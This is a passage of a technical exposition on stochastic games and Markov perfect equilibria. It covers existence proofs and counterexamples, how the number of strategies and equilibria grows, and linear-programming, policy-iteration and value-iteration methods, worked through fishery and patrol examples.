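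### One visit or every visit

Farina uses the map in the form above, where an agent tries an action at one visit to the state. Deng and colleagues let the agent take the action at every visit to that state, while it follows πⁱ everywhere else. In the harvest example, starting from the same fair-coin profile, the gain from taking is then about 0.73 in Good and 2.75 in Bad. The new probabilities of taking are about 0.711 in Good and 0.867 in Bad, instead of 0.608 in both.

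The two versions have the same fixed points. The gain from changing an action at every visit to a state equals the gain from changing it once, multiplied by the expected discounted number of visits to that state under the altered strategy. An agent that always takes in Bad never leaves it, so it makes ten discounted visits and gains 10 · 0.275 = 2.75. In Good, the expected discounted number of visits is about 2.65. This number is always at least 1 because play starts in the state being considered, so a change has a positive gain in one version exactly when it does in the other.

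Neither version requires listing the pure strategies. To apply f once, one solves a system of linear equations for each agent, with one unknown per state, and then compares single actions in each state. Deng and colleagues use this and a bound on how fast f can change to determine how hard it is to compute an MPE.

### The original proofs

Fink had in mind firms that compete for a market period after period, and allowed each firm its own discount factor. The proof matches each profile with the set of all best replies to it, rather than adjusting the probabilities a little. When the other agents' strategies are fixed, an agent's best values are the unique solution of a Bellman equation that maximizes over actions in every state. An agent with two equally good best actions can mix them in any proportion, so there can be many best replies. Fink therefore used Shizuo Kakutani's theorem, which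 extends Brouwer's to maps that assign a convex set to each point. Under the theorem's conditions, some point belongs to its own set, and here that point is a profile in which every agent plays a best reply.

The argument still works if each agent may use only a closed convex subset of its strategies. For example, a fishing authority could require every boat to restrain with probability at least 0.1 in every state, and the game would still have an equilibrium. Fink adds that, if payoffs are bounded, the result extends to countably many states, such as a stock measured in whole tonnes with no upper limit.

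Takahashi kept the number of states finite but allowed a continuum of actions, such as any catch between zero and some maximum. Payoffs and transitions vary continuously with the actions. Instead of a discount factor, the game has a positive chance of stopping after every stage, as in Shapley's model. The probability distributions over a continuum of catches form an infinite-dimensional set, so Takahashi used a generalisation of Kakutani's theorem by Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg.

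### Without discounting

At γ = 1 the proof fails at its first step, because every row of I − P adds up to 0 and the matrix therefore has no inverse. The long-run average, the usual substitute for the discounted total, can jump when a strategy changes slightly.

Suppose an agent is in a state that pays nothing and at each stage leaves it with probability x for a state that pays 1 for ever. If x is positive, however small, the agent is sure to leave eventually, and its long-run average is 1. If x = 0, the average is 0. With discounting, the value on the scale of a single stage is

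v(x) = γx / (1 − γ + γx),

which is continuous at 0, because an agent that leaves very late gains very little. It does become steeper there as γ approaches 1:

| Probability x of leaving | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.090 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.497 | 0.909 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.474 | 0.908 | 0.990 | 1 |

A jump of this kind makes the proof fail, but does not by itself rule out an equilibrium. In this example, it is an equilibrium for the agent to leave at once. Some games without discounting, however, have no stationary equilibrium. Hansen and Raskin (2019), in *A Stay-in-a-Set Game without a Stationary Equilibrium*, give an example with two agents and finitely many states, in which only one agent has a choice at a time. Each agent wants play to stay within its own set of states forever. The payoffs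 can jump here too, because an agent that leaves its set with any positive probability per stage is certain to leave it eventually.

If agents may use memory, every finite two-agent game has, for every tolerance, a strategy profile that is an approximate equilibrium in all sufficiently long versions of the game, with nearly the same payoffs in each. The same is true of some classes of games with more agents. Neyman described the general case in July 2026 as a foundational open problem.

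### A continuum of states

A model of a fishery may measure the stock as any number between 0 and 1. A stationary strategy is then a function on that whole interval, and the set of all such functions is too large for the proof above.

Suppose two agents play the coin game in each state. Divide the interval of states into narrow strips, and let both agents show heads in every odd-numbered strip and tails in every even-numbered one, so that their coins always match. As the strips become narrower, each agent's behaviour over any stretch of the interval looks more and more like a fair coin. But two independent fair coins match only half the time, so one of the conditions for the fixed-point theorem fails. If the fair coin counts as the limit of these strategies, the payoffs jump at the limit. If it does not, the strategies have no limit, and the set of strategies is not compact.

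Levy (2013), in *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium*, showed that the theorem itself fails as well. In one of Levy's games, a state consists of an infinite sequence of signs, each +1 or −1, and the name of the agent whose turn it is. That agent plays L or R. One of the two actions ends the game, and the other removes the first sign from the sequence and passes the turn to the next agent in a long cycle. The payoffs depend on the first sign:

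- If it is +1, R pays 0.3 and ends the game. L continues, and is worth 1 to the agent if the next agent plays L and 0 otherwise.
- If it is −1, L pays 0.7 and ends the game. R continues, and is worth 1 to the agent if the next agent plays L and 0 otherwise.

The cycle is so long that an agent can ignore its own next turn. If the next agent plays L with certainty or R with certainty, the best reply is therefore to match that action after +1 and choose the opposite one after −1. An agent is willing to randomise only if the next agent plays L with probability close to 0.3 (after +1) or close to 0.7 (after −1).

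Now suppose the game had a stationary equilibrium. Each state can follow from two earlier states, which differ only in the sign that the agent has removed. The next agent's probability of L cannot be close to both 0.3 and 0.7, so the agent randomises in at most one of these two states. Wherever an agent randomises, the next agent must randomise too. If we treat the signs as fair coin tosses, the states that follow the randomising states have twice the total probability of the randomising states, and the next agent randomises in all of them. The randomising states must therefore have total probability 0, so the agents play essentially pure actions almost everywhere.

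It follows that changing any single sign in the sequence reverses the action at the start. Half of all sequences must then lead to L, because each sequence has a partner that differs only in its first sign. Swapping two signs, on the other hand, changes either none of them or two, so it leaves the action the same. By the Hewitt–Savage zero-one law, an event that does not depend on the order of any finite number of independent tosses has probability 0 or 1. It cannot have probability ½, so the equilibrium does not exist. (The argument assumes that strategies are measurable, meaning regular enough for expected payoffs to be well defined.)

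In effect, a stationary equilibrium would require agents to determine whether an infinite sequence contains an even or an odd number of minus signs. Agents with memory only need to count the minus signs since the start. The agent who moves first plays L. Each later agent repeats the action that the rule prescribed for its predecessor if the predecessor's sign was +1, and plays the opposite action if it was −1. No agent gains by deviating from this rule.

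Levy's game has no approximate stationary equilibria when the tolerance is small enough, and this remains true after small changes to the payoffs, the transitions or the discount factor. Its transitions are deterministic, so the state can carry an unlimited amount of detail from one stage to the next. Many economic models instead assume some noise in the transitions, which formally means that all the distributions of the next state have densities relative to one fixed distribution. Approximate stationary equilibria always exist in such games, but exact ones need not.

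Levy's paper also gave a game with noise, but Andrew McLennan found a serious error in it. Levy and McLennan (2015), in *Corrigendum to "Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium"*, explain the error and present a new game by Levy that has no stationary equilibrium for any positive discount factor. Its state is a number t between 0 and 1. All payoffs in state 1 are zero, and play never leaves it. From any other state t, play moves to a random point between t and 1 with probability at most (1 − t)/16, and otherwise goes to state 1.

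The game has eight players, and the contradiction concerns the payoffs of two of them, C and D. Let W(t) be the pair of sums of C's and D's values over all states to the right of t. Levy chose the payoffs so that, in a stationary equilibrium, C's and D's values are never both zero below state 1, and the pair of values at t points away from W(t) for almost every t. The size of W(t) must then grow as t moves to the right. But W(1) = 0 because no states lie to the right of 1, and a size that is never negative cannot grow and end at 0.

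Two other agents, E and F, steer the payoffs of C and D in the required direction. The construction could fail if E and F randomised, so Levy made their payoffs depend on a function of t that is as erratic as a Brownian path. E and F therefore have a strict preference in almost every state.

Jean-François Mertens and T. Parthasarathy proved in 1987 that discounted games with very general state spaces, including a continuum of states, have subgame perfect equilibria in general strategies if the transitions vary continuously with the actions. The agents may need to remember past play in these equilibria. *Existence of SPE in Discounted Stochastic Games; Revisited and Simplified* (Levy, 2015) gives a shorter version of the proof.

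### Conditions that restore stationary equilibria

He and Sun (2017), in *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games*, trace the difficulty to a lack of convexity. In each state, the one-shot game that includes the value of the next state may have several equilibria. A stationary MPE selects one of them in every state so that the resulting values match those the agents assumed. If the selection switches between two equilibria on ever narrower strips of states, the payoffs approach an average of the two, which may not be an equilibrium payoff. Agents can attain this average if they all observe a public random signal before acting and use it to choose between the equilibria. Earlier work had shown that stationary equilibria with such a signal exist in games with noisy transitions.

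Under He and Sun's condition, part of the state can serve as the public signal. Suppose the state of a fishery consists of the stock and the weather, and that next season's weather varies continuously and does not depend directly on the current state or catch. The agents can then choose between equilibria according to the weather. Next season's weather affects an agent's choice of current catch only through the agent's average future payoff, and the agents can choose equilibria that produce any average a public signal would produce.

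In general, the condition requires that the density of the next state s′, given the current state s and joint action a, be a finite sum of products:

q(s′ | s, a) = Σⱼ qⱼ(s′, s, a) · ρⱼ(s′).

The factors qⱼ may depend on the current state and actions, but they depend on the next state only through coarse information, such as the stock. The factors ρⱼ may depend on every detail of the next state but not on the current state or actions. The coarse information must also not determine the rest of the state on any part of the state space with positive probability. He and Sun call a transition that meets these conditions a decomposable coarser transition kernel and prove that every game with one has a stationary MPE. If some single states have positive probability, only the remaining part of the transition has to meet the conditions.

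The condition covers several classes of games already known to have equilibria, including games with pure noise and games with finitely many actions whose transitions do not depend on the current state. It also covers new classes in which the distribution of a random shock may depend on discrete features of the previous stage. In He and Sun's example, two firms choose prices from a finite list. In some periods, only one firm can change its price. The distribution of the next demand shock depends on the prices and on which firms could act.

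Levy's game on the interval violates the condition. From state t, the next state is never below t, except that the game may end in state 1. The coarse information would therefore have to determine, for every t, whether the next state lies above or below t. That identifies the next state exactly, so no further information is left to serve as a signal.

He and Sun show that their condition is tight for this method of proof. The averaging argument can fail if the coarse information determines the rest of the state on some part of the state space, or if the sum has infinitely many terms. But the condition is not necessary for an equilibrium to exist. For example, if each agent's payoffs and transitions depended only on its own actions, a stationary equilibrium could exist even where the condition fails, because no agent would have to respond to another.

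## How the number of pure strategies grows with the number of states

The existence proof uses one probability distribution per agent and state, so it doesn't require listing the pure strategies. The most obvious way to look for an equilibrium, however, is to list every agent's pure strategies, compute the payoffs of every combination, and search for strategies that are best replies to each other. The length of the list limits this method to very small games.

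### One choice in every state

A pure stationary strategy assigns one action to each state. An agent with A actions in each of S states can choose the action for each state independently, so it has A^S such strategies. In the harvest example, an agent has 2² = 4. With two actions per state, there are 1,024 strategies for ten states, 1,048,576 for twenty and about 10¹⁵ for fifty.

With twenty states, each of these strategies is a list of twenty actions. A mixed strategy needs a probability for every such list, and since the probabilities add up to 1, an agent can choose A^S − 1 of them freely. A behavioural strategy needs only A − 1 free probabilities in each state, or S(A − 1) altogether. With twenty states and two actions, a mixed strategy has 1,048,575 free probabilities and a behavioural strategy has 20. Most of the extra probabilities describe how choices in different states are correlated,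 as in the mixture of "always restrain" and "always take". A behavioural strategy makes these choices independently.

The game itself also takes few numbers to write down. With two agents, two actions each and twenty states, there are 80 combinations of a state and a joint action. Each combination has two payoffs and twenty transition probabilities, so the whole game takes 80 · 22 = 1,760 numbers, plus the discount factor. A mixed strategy for one agent can take almost 600 times as many.

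### Three seasons of the harvest example

The number of strategies grows much faster if they may depend on more than the state. Suppose the fishery lasts three seasons and may start in either state. A decision point is any situation for which a strategy specifies an action. With two actions and d decision points, there are 2^d pure strategies.

| Kind of strategy | Decision points | Pure strategies |
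|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 2 states | 2² = 4 |
| Markov | 2 states in each of 3 seasons, 6 in total | 2⁶ = 64 |
| History-dependent | 2 + 8 + 32 = 42 histories | 2⁴² ≈ 4.4 trillion |

The 42 histories consist of two possible openings, eight histories after one season and 32 after two, because each history can continue with any of four joint actions. A fourth season adds 128 histories and brings the number of strategies to about 10⁵¹.

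Many of the 4.4 trillion strategies differ only after histories that the agent's own earlier actions rule out. If a strategy restrains in the first season, the actions it prescribes for histories in which the agent took in that season never matter. Suppose strategies that differ only in such actions count as the same. Each strategy then involves 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 choices, because only the opening state and the other agent's past actions can still vary. That gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 strategies, still far more than the 64 Markov ones.

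In the endless game, the number of Markov or history-dependent pure strategies is infinite. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, study an intermediate class, in which an agent may use the current state and at most the last K stages. They prove that for every K there is an equilibrium in which all agents use such strategies. This class has finitely many pure strategies, but K = 2 gives 4.4 trillion in the harvest example, because a strategy with a two-season memory must specify an action for each of the same 42 histories.

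### One large payoff table

Stationary strategies are the smallest of these classes. For them, the method described at the start of this section amounts to filling in a table with a row for each pure stationary strategy of agent 1 and a column for each one of agent 2. Each cell holds the two agents' discounted totals from a chosen starting state. Game theorists call this table the normal form. The two strategies for a cell determine a transition matrix P and each agent's payoffs r. To find the totals, one solves (I − γP)V = r, a system of S linear equations, for each agent.

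With two actions per state, the table has 2^S rows and 2^S columns, so 4^S cells:

| States | Strategies per agent | Cells | Time at a million cells per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | less than a second |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | about a second |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 1.1 trillion | about 13 days |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | about 10³⁰ | about 4 × 10¹⁶ years |

Each agent adds a dimension to the normal-form table, which has A^(nS) cells for n agents with A actions in each of S states. Three agents with two actions and ten states need about a billion cells. *Stochastic Potential Games* (2020) concludes that the normal form is unworkable even for modest numbers of players and states.

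The double oracle method may need only a small part of the table if an equilibrium uses few strategies. It starts with a few strategies for each agent and finds an equilibrium of that small table. It then adds each agent's best reply to the other's equilibrium strategy, and repeats this until the best replies bring no improvement.

A method that adds pure strategies as it runs may add all of them before it finishes. *XDO* (2021) reports a test of such a method on a small game with two rounds of rock-paper-scissors, of which the agents play only one. Player 1 picks the round and a move in it, which gives 2 × 3 = 6 pure strategies. Player 2 needs a move for each round, which gives 3² = 9. In all 150 trials from random starting strategies, the method added all six of player 1's strategies, and in 122 of them it also added all nine of player 2's.

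*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) proves more generally that, for every k, there is a zero-sum stochastic game on which the double oracle algorithm can take at least 2^(k−1) rounds, which is 524,288 for k = 20. The number of states in this game is proportional to k, the agents see everything, and some equilibrium uses only two pure strategies per agent. The bound is for the worst case, in which the algorithm starts from unfavourable strategies and makes an unfavourable choice whenever there are several equilibria or best replies.

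### Equilibria of the table that are not Markov perfect

The table has a second problem that faster computers would not solve. Here is the table for the harvest example when play starts in Good. "Conditional" means restraining in Good and taking in Bad, and "opposite" means taking in Good and restraining in Bad. Each cell lists agent 1's total first.

| Agent 1 \ Agent 2 | Always restrain | Conditional | Opposite | Always take |
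|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always restrain | 20, 20 | 20, 20 | 0, 15.79 | 0, 12 |
| Conditional | 20, 20 | 20, 20 | 9, 3 | 9, 12 |
| Opposite | 15.79, 0 | 3, 9 | 5.26, 5.26 | 1, 10 |
| Always take | 12, 0 | 12, 9 | 10, 1 | 10, 10 |

The table has five Nash equilibria in pure strategies, which are the four cells where each agent gets 20 and the cell where both always take. Only three of them are MPE. In the other two, one agent always restrains and the other is conditional, and as shown earlier, that profile is not an equilibrium when play starts in Bad. This cannot be seen from the table, because the stock never becomes Bad in those cells and so the two strategies have identical payoffs. For the same reason, the agents are also in equilibrium if either or both of them play any mixture of "always restrain" and "conditional", so the table has infinitely many equilibria.

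The two false equilibria disappear if Good and Bad each have a positive probability of being the starting state. Zhu and Lin include a distribution over starting states when they reduce a stochastic game to a table.

The mixed equilibria pose a different problem, which changing the starting distribution does not remove. Suppose each agent draws a strategy once, before play, choosing the conditional strategy with probability 1/9 and "always take" with probability 8/9. Starting from Good, the conditional strategy earns (1/9) · 20 + (8/9) · 9 ≈ 10.22 against this mixture, and "always take" earns the same, (1/9) · 12 + (8/9) · 10 ≈ 10.22. The other two strategies earn less than 3. Starting from Bad, both strategies in the mixture earn 10 and the other two earn 0. The mixture is therefore an equilibrium of the table for any starting distribution.

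The corresponding stationary strategy, in which each agent restrains in Good with probability 1/9 every season and takes in Bad, does not give an MPE, because taking in Good is then worth 10.22 and restraining only 9.23. When each agent draws a strategy only once, an agent who finds the stock still Good after the first season knows that the other drew the conditional strategy and will keep restraining. This makes restraint in the first season worth the risk. If the agents instead draw again every season, a Good stock gives no information about what the other will do next. *Different Strokes in Randomised Strategies* (Main and Randour, 2022) shows more generally that the equivalence of mixed and behavioural strategies depends on unlimited memory.

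The table also leaves out some MPE. Its equilibria all give each agent 20, 10.22 or 10 from Good, but three of the seven MPE found earlier have values of 11.49 or 13.76. Those three require a new random choice at every visit, which no mixture of the four strategies provides.

Zhu and Lin say that applying such table equilibria is an open problem and may be unjustified. They also show that finding a best reply to such a mixture can be much harder than finding one to a behavioural strategy. The agent must infer from play which strategy its opponent has drawn, so it faces a decision problem with a hidden state instead of an ordinary MDP. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (2023) raises two objections to treating a zero-sum Markov game as "a single, big normal-form game": the equilibria are in general not Markov perfect, and the game is too large to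 handle.

### Which actions each agent uses

One could search over behavioural strategies directly, without the table. The support of an agent's strategy in a state is the set of actions it uses there with positive probability. For a given choice of supports, the conditions for an MPE become equations, which make all actions in a support equally good, and inequalities, which ensure that no other action is better. The search would go through every choice of supports and try to solve the resulting system.

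With two actions there are three possible supports in a state: the first action, the second, or both. With A actions there are 2^A − 1. Each agent has a support in each of the S states, so n agents have (2^A − 1)^(nS) combinations of supports. For two agents with two actions, that is 3⁴ = 81 in the two-state harvest example, 3²⁰ or about 3.5 billion with ten states, and about 10¹⁹ with twenty.

Seven of the 81 combinations in the harvest example contain one equilibrium each, and the other 74 contain none. The earlier calculation began with only nine combinations because it looked first for equilibria in which both agents behave alike. Whether such a shortcut is available depends on the game.

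Each case is also harder to solve than in a one-shot game. *Rank-1 Games With Exponentially Many Nash Equilibria* (2012) notes that in a two-agent one-shot game without special ties, the two supports determine the equilibrium uniquely. The equations for such a game are linear in the probabilities. In a stochastic game, the value of the next state also depends on the probabilities, so the equations contain products of probabilities. The harvest example led to quadratic equations, with solutions such as √5/3, and larger games lead to systems of polynomial equations in many unknowns.

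### Games with exponentially many equilibria

A game may have exponentially many equilibria, so listing them all may take exponentially many steps, whatever the method. Suppose two boats each choose between the north and the south bank every season. Each earns 1 if they choose the same bank and 0 otherwise. The one-shot game has three equilibria: both go north, both go south, or each tosses a fair coin to choose.

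Suppose there are S states, such as S kinds of weather, with this game played in each, and the boats' choices don't affect how the weather changes. As in the harvest example, a stationary profile is an MPE exactly if the boats play a Nash equilibrium in every state once the payoffs include the value of the next state. Here that value is the same whichever bank the boats choose, so it adds a constant to the payoffs and leaves the three equilibria unchanged. The boats can play any of the three in each state, whatever they play in the others, so there are 3^S MPE, which is 59,049 with ten states and about 3.5 billion with twenty.

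Doraszelski and Escobar (2009), in *A Theory of Regular Markov Perfect Equilibria in Dynamic Stochastic Games*, prove that in almost all games a slight change in the payoffs changes each MPE only slightly. The boats' game has this property, so its 3^S equilibria all survive a small enough change in the payoffs and do not depend on exact ties. If the boats choose among A banks, each state has 2^A − 1 equilibria, one for every non-empty set of banks over which both boats can randomise evenly. *A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2024) completes the proof that this is the largest possible number for up to five actions each, if there are no special ties. With six actions each, the formula gives 63, but a known one-shot game has 75 equilibria. Repeating that game in every state would give 75^S MPE.

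Finding one MPE of the boats' game is trivial, because always going north is an equilibrium. When a game has exponentially many equilibria, listing them all is slow, but finding one isn't necessarily slow.

Economic models in which actions do affect the state can also have very many equilibria. In *Recursive Lexicographical Search*, Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning (2015) counted the MPE of a model in which two firms compete on price and can invest in the cheapest technology available. The state consists of each firm's production cost and the cost under that technology. Costs only fall, so play never returns to a state it has left. They could therefore work backwards from the last state and combine the equilibria of the individual states. Each state had one, three or five equilibria.

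| Possible cost levels | States | MPE | Time to find them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 127 | 0.008 seconds |
| 4 | 30 | 46,707 | 0.334 seconds |
| 5 | 55 | 192,736,405 | 45 minutes |

The running time grows in proportion to the number of equilibria. These totals are far below 3^S because many states allow only one equilibrium. With three cost levels, only the five states in which both firms lag behind the best technology can have more than one. A firm in this model either invests or does not, and a one-shot game with two actions each has at most three equilibria unless there are special ties. A state here can have five because play may remain in the same state, which makes the equilibrium conditions quadratic.

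Small changes in the rules can remove this multiplicity. If the firms take turns to invest and the technology is certain to improve in every period, the model with five cost levels has exactly one MPE. *Entry, Exit, and Technological Progress in Markov-Perfect Duopoly* (2026) obtains an essentially unique equilibrium by having its two firms decide only whether to stay in the market, and by considering only symmetric equilibria in which a more advanced firm never leaves while a less advanced rival stays.

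### Joint actions and state variables

Two other quantities in stochastic games grow exponentially, and authors sometimes call all of this growth the "curse of dimensionality". Every example in the table has two options for each item and reaches 2²⁰.

| What grows | Exponential in | Formula | Example with 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure stationary strategies of one agent | number of states | A^S | 20 states |
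| Joint actions in one state | number of agents | A^n | 20 boats |
| States | number of variables that describe them | k^m, for m variables with k values each | 20 fishing grounds, each Good or Bad |

If twenty boats share the fishery, the harvest example still has two states, and each boat still has four pure stationary strategies. A stationary profile takes only 40 numbers. But the table of payoffs and transitions needs a row for every state and joint action, so it grows from eight rows to 2,097,152. *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (2022) describes this kind of growth, saying that the complexity of most games increases exponentially with the number of players. Some games have a shorter description. If the boats are identical and the outcome depends only on how many of them take, the table only needs to list the outcomes for 0 to 20 takers in each state.

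Third, the number of states can itself grow exponentially with the number of variables that a state records. If a company fishes twenty separate grounds and the state records which of them are Good, there are 2²⁰ states. Even if the company's only choices are to restrain everywhere or take everywhere, it has 2^1,048,576 pure stationary strategies, a number with more than 315,000 digits. In models of industries, the variables are often characteristics of firms, so the number of states grows exponentially with the number of firms. Adding past play to the state has the same effect. Garrido-Merchán points out that a repeated game is exactly a stochastic game whose states are histories, but that this does not yield an algorithm, because the number of histories grows exponentially with time.

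*Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players* (2010) considers industries in which each firm cares only about its own state and how many other firms are in each state. This reduces the number of states considerably. Twenty firms with ten possible quality levels have 10²⁰ combinations if we track each firm by name, but about 10 million if we count only how many firms are at each level. The paper concludes that, even with this reduction, economists can compute an MPE only in models with few firms and few individual states.

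Computer scientists measure an algorithm's running time relative to the length of the game's description. That description usually grows exponentially with the number of agents or state variables, so even reading the game takes exponentially long unless it has a shorter form. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* gives the example of Go on boards of any size. Writing Go as a stochastic game would require listing exponentially many states, so its known difficulty does not carry over to games whose states fit in a short list.

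The number of strategies grows much faster than the description of the game. With two agents and two actions each, describing the game takes 1,760 numbers for twenty states and 10,400 for fifty. With fifty states, each agent has about 10¹⁵ pure stationary strategies. This does not prove that such a game is hard to solve, because a single agent in an MDP with fifty states and two actions has just as many, and standard methods find a best one without listing them.

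## Solving one-agent and zero-sum games without listing strategies

A single agent can find a best strategy by solving a linear program, which has only 50 variables and 100 constraints for an MDP with 50 states and two actions. Two-player zero-sum games can also be solved without listing strategies, although the methods that are fastest in theory date from autumn 2026. In both cases the unknowns are values, one for each state.

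### A linear program for one agent

A linear program makes a linear expression as small or as large as possible, subject to a list of linear inequalities. For an MDP with S states and A actions, the program is

minimise Σ V(s), subject to V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state s and action a.

The linear program has S variables, one for each state, and S · A constraints, one for each pair of a state and an action. If some numbers V satisfy all the constraints, then whatever the agent does at a stage, its payoff plus the discounted V of the next state is at most the V of the current state. Adding this up over all stages, as in the proof of the one-step test, shows that no strategy earns more than V(s) from s. The values of the best strategy also satisfy the constraints, because no one-step change improves on them. They are therefore the smallest solution in every state at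 once, and minimising the sum of the variables finds them. In each state, the best actions are those whose constraints hold with equality at this solution.

In the harvest example, an agent whose partner always restrains faces an MDP with two states. Write G and B for the values of Good and Bad. The constraints for restraining and taking in Good, and then in Bad, are

G ≥ 2 + 0.9G, G ≥ 3 + 0.9B, B ≥ 0.9G, B ≥ 1 + 0.9B.

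The first constraint gives G ≥ 20, and the third then gives B ≥ 18. The other two hold strictly at G = 20 and B = 18, so these are the values. The constraints for restraint hold with equality in both states, so the best reply is always to restrain. This game has four constraints and four pure strategies, but a game with twenty states and two actions in each would have 40 constraints and 1,048,576 pure strategies.

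Every linear program with a solution has a dual, a companion program with the same optimal value. Here the dual's variables are the occupancies μ(s, a), the discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The dual maximises the sum of μ(s, a) · r(s, a), subject to one equation per state that balances the visits to it. If play starts once in each state, "always restrain" has occupancy 19 for restraining in Good and 1 for restraining in Bad. Its total discounted reward is 19 · 2 + 1 · 0 = 38, which equals the sum of its values from Good and Bad, 20 + 18.

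The possible occupancies form a polytope, and each of its corners corresponds to one pure stationary strategy. One equation per state and the condition that no occupancy is negative define the polytope, however many corners it has. Linear programming algorithms work from this short description.

### Policy iteration

Policy iteration starts with a pure strategy and computes its values by solving a system of linear equations. It then switches to a better action in every state where a one-step change would raise the payoff, and repeats. Each round of switches raises the value of at least one state and lowers none, so the method never returns to an earlier strategy. When no switch helps, the strategy is a best reply by the one-step test.

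Suppose the agent in the harvest example starts with "always take" while its partner always restrains. The value of this strategy is 10 in Bad and 3 + 0.9 · 10 = 12 in Good.

| State | Value of taking | Restraining once, then taking |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 12 | 2 + 0.9 · 12 = 12.8 |
| Bad | 10 | 0 + 0.9 · 12 = 10.8 |

Restraint is better in both states, so the agent switches both actions. The values rise to 20 and 18. Taking once would now give only 19.2 and 17.2, so the method stops after examining two of the four strategies.

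Two pure strategies differ in at most S states, so at most S well-chosen switches lead from any pure strategy to a best one. Policy iteration can take more, and how long it can take depends on the discount factor. Stating the results requires distinguishing polynomial from strongly polynomial algorithms. An algorithm is polynomial if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. It is strongly polynomial if, in addition, the number of arithmetic operations depends only on how many numbers the input contains, not on how many digits they have.

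Yinyu Ye proved in 2011 that policy iteration is strongly polynomial for MDPs if γ is fixed. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, 2026) cites a recent result that the number of rounds can be exponential in the number of states if γ is part of the input, even when transitions are deterministic. Linear programming avoids this exponential growth because Khachiyan's ellipsoid method solves every linear program in polynomial time, though its number of operations grows with the number of digits in the data (Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*).

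### Two opposed agents

In a two-agent zero-sum game, agent 2 loses whatever agent 1 gains, so a single payoff describes both agents' interests. A one-stage game of this kind is a matrix game, which can be written as a table of numbers. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that it has a value, meaning that agent 1 has a mixed strategy that earns at least this amount on average whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2 has one that holds agent 1's average payoff to at most this amount. Solving a small linear program gives the value and both strategies.

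Shapley's theorem of 1953 extends this to discounted stochastic games. In every state s, agent 1 can guarantee itself a value v(s), and agent 2 can prevent it from getting more. Farina notes that the value is the same whether the agents may use all strategies or only stationary ones. A pair of optimal stationary strategies is an MPE, and every MPE of the game gives the same values. In the harvest example, by contrast, an agent can get 10 or 20 from Good depending on the equilibrium.

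Shapley's proof uses an operator T that turns one list of estimated values into another. For each state, it forms the matrix game whose entries are the current payoff plus the discounted estimate of the next state, and takes the value of that game:

(Tv)(s) = val[ r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) v(s′) ],

where a and b are the two agents' actions and "val" stands for the value of the matrix game.

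The operator is a contraction, meaning it brings any two lists of estimates closer together. Suppose the lists v and w differ by at most d in every state. The corresponding entries of the matrix games then differ by at most γd, because an average of differences cannot exceed the largest one. If agent 1 uses its optimal strategy for the first matrix in the second, its guaranteed payoff falls by at most γd, so the value of the second game is at most γd lower. Exchanging the matrices shows that the second value is also at most γd higher. Tv and Tw therefore differ by at most γd in every state.

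It follows that T has exactly one fixed point v*, and that repeated application of T approaches it from any starting list. To see that v* is the value of the game, let agent 1 play, in every state, an optimal strategy of the matrix game built from v*. Its expected payoff plus the discounted v* of the next state is then at least the current v*, whatever agent 2 does. Summing over the stages shows that agent 1 earns at least v*(s) from s, even against an opponent with memory. By the same argument agent 2 can hold it to v*(s). (A matrix game in which the agents' interests are not opposed can have several equilibria with different payoffs, so general-sum games have no such operator.)

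For example, a patrol boat and a poacher each choose one of two bays every night, without seeing the other's choice. If they choose the same bay, the patrol earns 1 and play ends. Otherwise it earns 0 and they play again the next night. With v as the value of this state, the matrix game is:

| | Poacher goes north | Poacher goes south |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol goes north | 1 | γv |
| Patrol goes south | γv | 1 |

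Both players should choose each bay with probability ½, which gives the game the value (1 + γv)/2. Setting this equal to v gives v = 1/(2 − γ), or about 0.909 at γ = 0.9. Applying T repeatedly, starting from an estimate of 0, gives 0.5, 0.725, 0.826 and 0.872. The nth number is the value of a game that stops after n nights.

### Discount factors close to 1

Repeated application of T is called value iteration, and it also works for a single agent. If the payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the estimates start at 0, the initial error is at most 1/(1 − γ). After k rounds it is at most γᵏ/(1 − γ). A state that pays 1 for ever reaches this bound exactly. The number of rounds that guarantee an error of at most 0.01 is:

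| Discount factor | Rounds |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 917 |
| 0.999 | about 11,500 |
| 0.9999 | about 138,000 |

Each additional 9 in γ adds one digit to the description of the game and multiplies the number of rounds by more than ten. The number of rounds is therefore exponential in the number of digits of γ, and for this reason plain iteration can be exponential in the input size, as Soleymani and Farina (2026) point out in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*. In the patrol game the error is multiplied by γ/2 each round, so iteration stays fast even when γ is close to 1, but a general guarantee must also cover the slow games.

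The linear program for one agent does not extend to zero-sum games with two. In states where agent 1 moves, the value is the smallest number that is at least the value of every option, while in states where agent 2 moves, it is the largest number that is at most the value of every option. No simple linear objective selects both. If the agents move at the same time, the constraints also contain products of agent 2's unknown probabilities and the unknown values.

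Simultaneous moves can make the value of a game irrational, whereas the optimal value of a linear program with rational data is always rational. Suppose the patrol again earns 1 for choosing the same bay and 0 otherwise, but play continues only if both go north. The value then satisfies v = (1 + γv)/(2 + γv). At γ = 0.9, v is (√481 − 11)/18, or about 0.607. An algorithm can calculate such a value to any number of digits but cannot write it as a fraction.

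### Turn-based games

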